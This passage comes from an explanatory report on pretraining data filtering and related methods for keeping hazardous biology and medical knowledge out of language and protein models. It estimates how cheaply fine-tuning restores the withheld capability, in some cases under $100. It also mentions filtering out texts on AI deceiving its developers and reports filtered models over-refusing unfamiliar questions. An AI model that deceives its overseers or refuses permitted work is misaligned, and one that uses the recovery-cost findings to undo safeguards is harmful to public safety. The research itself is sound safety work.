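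A company that keeps its weights private can even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text. It could leave hazardous biology out of pretraining and connect the model to a restricted library only for approved researchers. The hospital microbiologist would then get an answer that an anonymous user would not. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because users decide what goes into the prompt.

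The models were also small and had little training. The unfiltered model scored 53% on WMDP's full set of biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size. None of the models had the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. These experiments cannot rule out that a more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from harmless text.

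### Why filtering suits facts better than attitudes

Filtering has worked less well at preventing bad behaviour. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, as did a team led by Maini. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

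O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models with harmful requests. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to further training than the unfiltered ones, and a prompt with examples of compliance worked much better on them.

Their explanation is that facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, while an attitude requires no precise information. A model that has never seen Ada Morvan's seven-digit telephone number has to pick from about ten million possibilities. Whether to insult a user is nearly a yes-or-no choice, and the words for an insult are common in ordinary text. A few examples in the prompt are enough to show the model how to respond, but they can't supply the telephone number unless one of them contains it.

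This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment behind it used small models. It also leaves cases in between, such as programming ability, which is more than a list of facts and which a model develops from a huge number of harmless documents. A filter aimed at cyberattacks would either remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers or leave most of the skill in place. Hazardous biology is easier to filter because it is hard to write about in detail without using unusual words.

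Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, along with documents that encourage such deception. If the hypothesis is right, this filtering would do more to keep a model from learning particular techniques than to change its inclination to deceive.

### Which developers filter their data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, says that the company removed harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using its filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. OpenAI also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high biological or chemical risk. This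 test did not measure how much the filtering contributed to that result.

Anthropic has published more about its method, though only for experimental models. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage when the options were shown and all of it when they were hidden. Chen and colleagues chose a setting that caused no significant loss in science, mathematics, code or prose. They did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

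Other companies have said less. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, several developers, including Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content. According to the paper, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive" and could be filtering without anyone knowing. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

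Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe pretraining data filtering as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited it to justify open release, and warns that in protein models the protection may not survive fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, which released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, alongside safety tests and staged releases.

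## Medical knowledge removed token by token

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* dropped whole documents, which also removed a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to limit their models' knowledge of medicine without limiting their knowledge of biology or anything else. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

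Radford's earlier work on the language model GPT-2 suggests why single tokens matter. GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally contained a little of it. A document filter could have prevented this only by discarding all those pages.

Rathi and Radford tried two variants. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. If m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss for a text becomes

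$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. In the sentence "The farmer caught malaria and missed the harvest", for example, "malaria" counts as medical. Under loss masking, the word is still in the input when the model predicts the rest of the sentence, so the model can learn that malaria keeps people from working. Under removal, the input shows only that the farmer caught something, so the model has less to learn about malaria, but the text is missing a word.

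### Labelling the tokens

The definition of medicine included human physiology, virology and neurology as well as symptoms and treatments. It left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, among other things. To apply it, Rathi and Radford needed text with a label on every token, which hardly exists.

They made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took an existing one for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had language models describe its features, and kept about 600 that seemed medical. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

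Running Gemma over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 8.2 million tokens this way and trained a classifier on them that takes much less compute to run. It uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because it may need the words on both sides to tell whether a "virus" infects people or computers. On web text it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter.

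Whole documents were a poor unit for filtering. A document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so dropping them would discard about as much other text as medical text. It would also leave a lot of medical text behind, since about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with stricter and looser filters and found that token filtering could reduce performance on medicine as much as document filtering did, with less harm to performance on biology.

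### Compute slowdown

To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation filtering wastes, as far as medicine is concerned. Suppose a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of computation has a loss of 3.5 on medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches 3.5 with only 10 units (the figures are invented). The compute slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100. In general, if the filtered model used computation C_f and ended with loss L_f,

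$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b},\qquad\text{where } L_b(C_b)=L_f$$

and L_b(C) is the loss that an unfiltered model reaches with computation C.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. Each model's training text was proportional to its size, so computation grew with the square of the number of parameters. These slowdowns therefore mean that the models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models of 22 million parameters for token removal and 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation.

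The gap between 7,000 and 30 also looks larger than the difference in how the models predict. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, roughly as C^−α with a small α. If the unfiltered model has loss L_b at the same computation as the filtered one, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\left(\frac{L_f}{L_b}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If α is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, a loss 1.4 times as high means a 29-fold slowdown, and a loss 2.4 times as high means a roughly 6,300-fold slowdown.

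The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the American licensing exam. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the models' free-form answers to common health questions, and rated those from the models with token filtering at least ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered model.

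Many of the wrong answers were fluent. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with removal told a user who wanted to tell a cold from Covid that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". Filtering removed medical knowledge but didn't stop the models from answering medical questions, so a developer who wants fewer hallucinations has to do something more.

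Rathi and Radford then trained the models further on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as much text for token removal as for the unlearning method RMU, three times as much for loss masking and 1.5 times as much for document filtering. RMU started with a far higher loss on medical text than any filtered model, but most of that difference disappeared within a few training steps. As models grew, the further training needed to undo each method shrank as a share of pretraining, and it shrank fastest for RMU.

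They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages that filtering misses. The next section covers later work by Maiwald and colleagues, who measured the effect of model size in protein models.

### Refusing questions on an unfamiliar subject

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject should still refuse to discuss it, but there was reason to doubt that it could learn to refuse. The blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021) compared the problem, with some reservations, to raising an anti-racist child, who needs to learn what racism is and how to oppose it.

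Later experiments with toxic text supported the worry. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering toxic pages out of pretraining made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. Without intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, models that had seen some 4chan text were less toxic than models that had seen none.

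Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out medicine causes the same problem. They trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tried them on new questions of both kinds. To their surprise, the model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

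Their explanation is that the model with token removal only has to detect words it has never learned to predict. This doesn't work for toxicity, because insults consist mostly of ordinary words. In a further test that fits this account, small models with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

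Such a model could therefore learn to refuse all medical questions, but a developer would struggle to train it to treat two branches of medicine differently. It might also refuse harmless questions on any subject that was rare in its training data, and a test with ordinary requests would hardly reveal this. But this kind of refusal would have prevented the answer about botulism. A model that declines whenever a subject is unfamiliar is also close to what a developer wants for reducing hallucination.

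### When the labels are wrong

The token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford deliberately made the classifier less accurate by flipping some of its decisions at random. Flipping one in ten, for instance, raises the error rate to about 19%. The first added errors weakened the filter most.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. Suppose a low threshold removes 99% of the medical tokens and 40% of the rest (again invented figures). A large model can still learn history or chemistry from the remaining 60% of the non-medical text. In Rathi and Radford's tests, aggressive filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as models grew, although they somewhat lowered performance on everything.

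Token labels can also start out crude. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document, trained a token classifier on that, and got a filter only slightly worse than the original. Token classifiers trained on the output of a much weaker classifier became better than their teacher, and document classifiers did not. That matters for subjects where good labels are scarce. (Gradient routing, which a later section covers, aims to cope with text that has no label at all.)

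Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective by the slowdown measure. A developer who filters only the last stage of training should therefore expect a much weaker effect.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would select tokens by topic, so it may miss tokens on other topics that also teach medicine. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for tracing what a model learned from which data, and selects tokens by their measured influence instead. In one test, the library's developers trained the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biosecurity text. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. They did not compare this with choosing tokens by topic, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain from using influence instead.

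### Gradient ascent during pretraining

DETER, the method by Glarou and Jaggi that the previous section introduced, combines filtering with gradient ascent on some of the removed text.

The filter is deliberately aggressive, removing documents from the most medical down until it has taken out 20% of all tokens. On test documents, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. Gradient ascent used only the quarter of the removed text ranked most medical, about 94% of which was medical, because including a harmless document would train the model against useful knowledge. There is one ascent step for every 50 ordinary steps, which adds about 2% to the computation.

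Gradient ascent does less damage here than it does to a finished model, because the ordinary training steps in between keep restoring whatever the model needs for other text. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six gentler or more specific objectives with models of 113 million parameters, such as making predictions on medical text as uncertain as possible. None gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

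Training programs adjust the weights using running averages of past updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. In a 113-million-parameter model, using one set of averages for both raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but it also raised the loss on biology by 25.60 instead of 0.57. The extra damage to medicine disappeared within a few steps of further training, and the two versions took almost the same amount of text to restore. A very high loss at release is therefore a poor guide to tamper resistance, as RMU also showed.

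The table shows how many million tokens from medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the model with document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
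| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Token removal did less well here than in Rathi and Radford's tests. It needed about twice as much text as document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as much in theirs. Rathi and Radford's largest model was bigger, and the two studies used different filters and training methods, so either result might change under other conditions. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and have not yet combined DETER with token filtering.

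### What "twenty times harder" is worth

The largest DETER model trained on about 20 billion tokens. Restoring its medical loss took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that total, compared with 0.10 million, or about 0.0005%, for filtering alone. If pretraining had taken a week, the same hardware would process the larger amount in about a minute and the smaller in three seconds, or roughly 51 training steps against two or three. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small. Although DETER raises the compute needed about twentyfold, the extra minute is almost no barrier.

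The difference in tokens could matter more as an obstacle to finding enough text. If a medical paper runs to 8,000 tokens, 2.09 million tokens is about 260 papers and 0.10 million is about a dozen. Anyone can download 260 medical papers, but on a subject with very little public text, having to find twenty times as much might stop someone. Nobody has tested DETER on such a subject.

Restoring the loss on medical papers is also different from restoring medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the right answers to medical questions, relative to an unfiltered model, before further training and again when each model had caught up on the papers. At 521 million parameters, the figures were:

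| Method | Before further training | After catching up on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token removal | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on the papers without improving on the questions, presumably because it had learned little more than the papers' vocabulary and style. So the 0.10 million tokens, and the factor of twenty that depends on them, greatly understate how much training an attacker would need to get useful medical answers.

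Glarou and Jaggi extended the further training of their largest models to 16 million tokens. By the end, DETER still did worse on medical questions than document filtering, as intended, but it had come level with token removal. A developer who cares about how well a model answers questions, rather than how well it predicts papers, might therefore get similar protection from token removal without gradient ascent.

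Even measuring a model's answers carefully would cover only the kinds of further training that someone had tried. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a lack of information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They also argue from tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models that the measured advantage of filtering can depend heavily on how the attack is set up.

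## Viral proteins left out of biological models

Some open-weight models work with biological sequences instead of text, and their developers filter training data too. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, usually by predicting parts that the training program has hidden, as Biohub's *ESM3* describes. Genome language models learn from DNA in a similar way, often by predicting the next letter.

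To fill the gaps well, a model has to learn which amino acids can go where. According to *Unveiling the ghost*, a review of machine learning in virology, a protein's sequence in theory contains all of the protein's information. If almost every known version of an enzyme has the same amino acid at one position, a change there probably damages the enzyme. A trained model can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation without having seen any laboratory results. If a is the original amino acid and b its replacement, the score is

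$$s=\log p(b\mid\text{rest of the protein})-\log p(a\mid\text{rest of the protein})$$

Suppose the model gives the original a probability of 0.60, one replacement 0.30 and another 0.03 (invented figures). The scores are −0.7 and −3.0, so the model predicts that the second replacement is much more disruptive. Scores like these help researchers find mutations that cause disease, but they might also help someone modify a dangerous virus.

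### What the developers withheld

The Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, built the genome model Evo 2 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that the team left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers' reason, which was to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

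EvolutionaryScale removed virus-related data from the training set of ESM3-open, a protein model. It also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

This kind of filtering is simpler than filtering web pages because sequence databases record which organism each entry comes from. A developer can remove all viral proteins without using a classifier, which, when filtering web pages, might mistake an unrelated page for virology.

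Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes to test whether this would undo the effect of leaving viral data out of its original training. The model got much better at predicting the genomes it had trained on, but only slightly better at predicting others. Its score for identifying consequential mutations in a virus it had not trained on rose from 0.5, which is chance level, to 0.59, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. The recovery looks partial, although Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

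### Four filters and five model sizes

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained their own models to make this comparison. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. Each filter in the table also removed everything that the filters above it removed.

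| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar ones from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

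They measured the loss on hidden amino acids and compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The next table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the results on viral tasks.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
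| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

A loss 0.173 higher means the model gave the right amino acid a probability about 16% lower on average, since e^−0.173 is 0.84. On non-viral proteins, the loss never changed by more than 0.008. The changes in correlation at the three smallest sizes could be due to chance.

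Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because they would otherwise have learned more about viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 for both. The largest filtered model was also 2.8 percentage points worse than its unfiltered counterpart at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, but slightly better for non-viral proteins.

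Filtering mostly worsened predictions for a few virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses best, so their loss had more room to rise. Retroviruses also made up 6 of the 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral mutations, and the correlation on those 6 sets fell by 0.342. Without them, the average fall would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.124. The correlation for the influenza family fell by only 0.018. At 650 million parameters, viruses on official biosecurity control lists accounted for less than 6% of the total rise in loss. An average over all viruses therefore makes the filter look more protective than it was for most of the viruses that developers worry about.

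### From operations to dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had withheld. Average performance returned to the unfiltered model's level at every size. Restoring the largest model's loss on viral proteins required the most training, up to 1.31 billion tokens.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and the team assumed that a real training run would achieve 34% of that, at a rental price of $4 an hour:

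$$6\times(3\times10^{9})\times(1.31\times10^{9})\approx 24\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

$$\frac{24\times10^{18}}{0.34\times(989\times10^{12})\times3600}\approx 20\ \text{hours},\qquad 20\times\$4\approx\$80$$

The team tested this model at only four points during the further training, so they know only that recovery cost between $47 and $79. At the same prices, recovery cost $14 to $15 for the 650-million-parameter model, about a dollar for the 150-million-parameter model, and less than 15 cents for the two smallest. By the same calculation, pretraining the largest model would cost roughly $19,000, about 240 times as much as restoring what the filter had kept out.

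The recovery seems to have been thorough. After the team trained the unfiltered and restored models on laboratory measurements, they scored within 0.001 of each other on viral mutations that were not in the training data. But the restored models got slightly worse on non-viral proteins, and they still scored below the unfiltered models on a few individual viral tests.

Harmless data also restored some of the lost performance. Training the largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained well ahead. The training may have taught both models how to judge mutations in general, without supplying what the filter had removed.

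Maiwald and colleagues report that the further training needed, as a share of pretraining, rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text, found that it fell. Much of this conflict may arise because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more. When the operations are converted back into tokens, the protein model with 3 billion parameters needed two to five times as many as the one with 150 million, although it was 20 times as large. If pretraining had grown in proportion to size, the share would probably have fallen in the protein models too.

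### A price for undoing Deep Ignorance

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their further training on hazardous biology papers took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four training runs described, so a single run would take about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

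A separate calculation supports the figure. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 10 hours at the speed assumed for the protein models. One such run might not be enough for full recovery, but even five times as much training would cost only about $250.

### Why studies disagree about durability

*Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as a large improvement in tamper resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable. Both can be right, because filtering can be ten times harder to undo than earlier safeguards and still be cheap to undo. The choice of unit also affects which model looks most resistant. The table puts three experiments on a common scale, using the protein study's assumptions about chips and prices.

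| Model | Result measured | Steps | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Loss on viral proteins, fully restored | 3,000–5,000 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion | Answers on hazardous biology, after the longest training tried | 10,000 | 305 million | 0.06% | about $42 |
| DETER, 1 billion | Loss on medical papers, fully restored | about 51 | 2.09 million | 0.01% | about 4 cents |

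*Deep Ignorance* looks the most durable when measured in steps, but each step in the protein study used more than eight times as many tokens, and the protein model is ahead on every other measure. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,000 steps of further training on Evo 2 took 28.9 H100-hours, or about $116 at $4 an hour. That is a fifth as many steps as in *Deep Ignorance*, at more than twice the cost.

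A share of pretraining has the opposite problem, because it depends on how much the developer trained the model. If a company doubled the pretraining and the same further training still undid the filter, the share would halve even though the attacker's cost had not changed. The cost in money is easier to interpret, but it falls as chips get cheaper.

Loss and task performance can recover at different rates, so a study that reports only one can give a misleading picture of the other. The largest protein model regained its ability to rank viral mutations for about $16 to $24, well before its loss had fully recovered. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on medicine, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than a model with filtering alone, well after its own loss on papers had recovered.

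Researchers also differ in how much effort they put into the attack. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies, whose longest training runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. A safeguard that survives 8 steps may have faced only a weak test. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that restored each of their models with the fewest tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same settings for protein models of every size. The protein models might therefore take less training to restore than Maiwald and colleagues found.

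### When the data are the expensive part

None of these prices include finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues already had the withheld proteins, and they consider it fair to assume that others could get them because most of the relevant sequences are public. Hazardous text may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial help from experts. If so, the $50 of computing is a trivial part of the total, and a filter could still deter someone who lacks the data.

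Skill is another barrier, since some people who might misuse a language model don't know how to train one, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. This probably excludes many casual users, but it is a weak defence against a well-funded group, which could hire someone with that knowledge. The protein tests measure predictions about viral proteins, so restoring a model's score on them does not amount to making a weapon. No benchmark yet converts those scores into a risk of harm.

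Because training data is important, governments and database operators can control access to data as well as to models. At 650 million parameters, narrower filters mainly hurt predictions about the virus families they removed and had little effect on families that stayed in the training data. Wei and colleagues likewise found that Evo 2 could extend what it learned to a closely related species after less than an H100-hour of training, but had much more difficulty with a different genus. If a model cannot easily fill such gaps from other viruses, restricting access to newly collected sequences could keep a filter effective for longer. Restricting access would do little about sequences that people have already downloaded, and it could slow legitimate work. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what models can do with viruses may hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an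 epidemic.

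## Removable modules for sensitive knowledge

Leaving viral data out of pretraining withholds that knowledge from vaccine designers as well as attackers. A developer could serve the two groups differently by pretraining one model on filtered data and another on everything, but this would double the cost of pretraining, which is the largest expense. Gradient routing could produce both versions in one training run by letting chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. The model still trains on the sensitive text, but most of what it learns from that text is stored in a part the developer can delete or switch off.

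### Blocking some of the updates

To work out how each weight should change, the training program starts from the loss and goes backwards through the layers, calculating how sensitive the loss is to each neuron's activation. This sensitivity is the gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied the gradient at chosen neurons by a number m that depends on the text. If a neuron's activation is a, the program replaces it with

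$$a'=m\,a+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the program calculates gradients. The result always equals a, so the model's prediction stays the same. But the neuron receives only m times its usual gradient, and if m is zero, the weights that feed it learn nothing from that text.

To remove knowledge of a subject, the researchers first add neurons to some layers of an untrained model. During training, masks reduce how much the original neurons in those layers learn from sensitive tokens, so most of that learning happens in the added neurons. The researchers then delete the added neurons and briefly train the model on ordinary text to repair the damage caused by the deletion.

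Deleting a module can do large damage to the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined learning from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on general web text. After 32 training steps on web text and up to 20 on two biology papers, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on other biology papers. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the model had lost more than those particular words. Still, an increase of 0.18 means the probability of the right token fell by only about 17% on average.

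### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), a later version from December 2025, avoids most of this damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* tested it on a model meant to lose its knowledge of biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of 32 attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) for biology. Each text's label then determined which weights that text could change.

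| Label on the text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights the text may change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Confidently not biology | All except the biology weights, which are set to zero | All except the biology weights |
| None, or uncertain | All | All |

Because the model sometimes trains with the biology weights at zero, it learns to work without them. When training ends, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

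SGTM calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the updates to protected weights. Cloud and colleagues' masks also alter the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training. On the biology task, a model trained with their masks finished with about the same losses as a filtered model had a fifth of the way through its training.

The model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which an automatic classifier had labelled 3.7% as biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and one that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). They expressed each result as a compute penalty. If an unfiltered model trained with computation C, and could have matched the other model's loss with only C′, then

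$$\text{penalty}=1-\frac{C'}{C}$$

| Subject | Weak filtering | Strict filtering | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than strict filtering and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. Its penalty on general knowledge is about 6% relative to the unfiltered model and about 14% relative to weak filtering. The second figure is larger because the filtered models used the computation they saved to train on more general text, so they did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered model.

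Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text after either SGTM or strict filtering, about seven times as much as after the unlearning method RMU. After weak filtering, it took 85 million. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to equalise general knowledge, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

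A developer who wants to offer both versions also needs the model to be good at biology before the deletion. This model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the computation, a penalty of 85%. Reserving more neurons and letting biology text change some shared weights reduced that penalty to 30%. These changes also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%, which means the deletion removed less of the biology. The better the biology is isolated, the less the model can use biology text to improve the shared weights its predictions depend on.

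### Why unlabelled text settles in the right place

If a developer can label sensitive text well enough to route it, filtering that text out would be simpler. But routing has an advantage when some labels are missing, because unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update the reserved weights anyway. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Suppose labelled articles have already taught the biology neurons to help predict words such as "mitochondria", and the model then trains on an unlabelled biology article with the whole network active. The model gives the right token a probability p of 0.8, compared with 0.1 if the biology neurons were absent (invented figures). Training pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the general weights have much less left to learn. The biology neurons also respond strongly to the article, so they take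 up more of the remaining change. If a model is instead trained on filtered data and the filter misses this article, the model has no biology neurons to help, and its general weights learn from the article at full strength.

This explanation holds only if the reserved neurons are active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own block of neurons and uses only one block at a time, so it does not meet that condition. Cloud and colleagues tried to make small models forget children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. With DEMix, deleting the forest block removed nothing unless every such story had a label. Gradient routing outperformed data filtering whenever some labels were missing.

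Absorption can also extend to related words. In another experiment, researchers confined learning about the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. That dimension also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words.

*Beyond Data Filtering* measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text ends up in the general weights, using very small models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the Spanish weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as much. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

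The mechanism is only partly clear. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suspect that the direction of those updates matters as well as their size.

### One core and four modules

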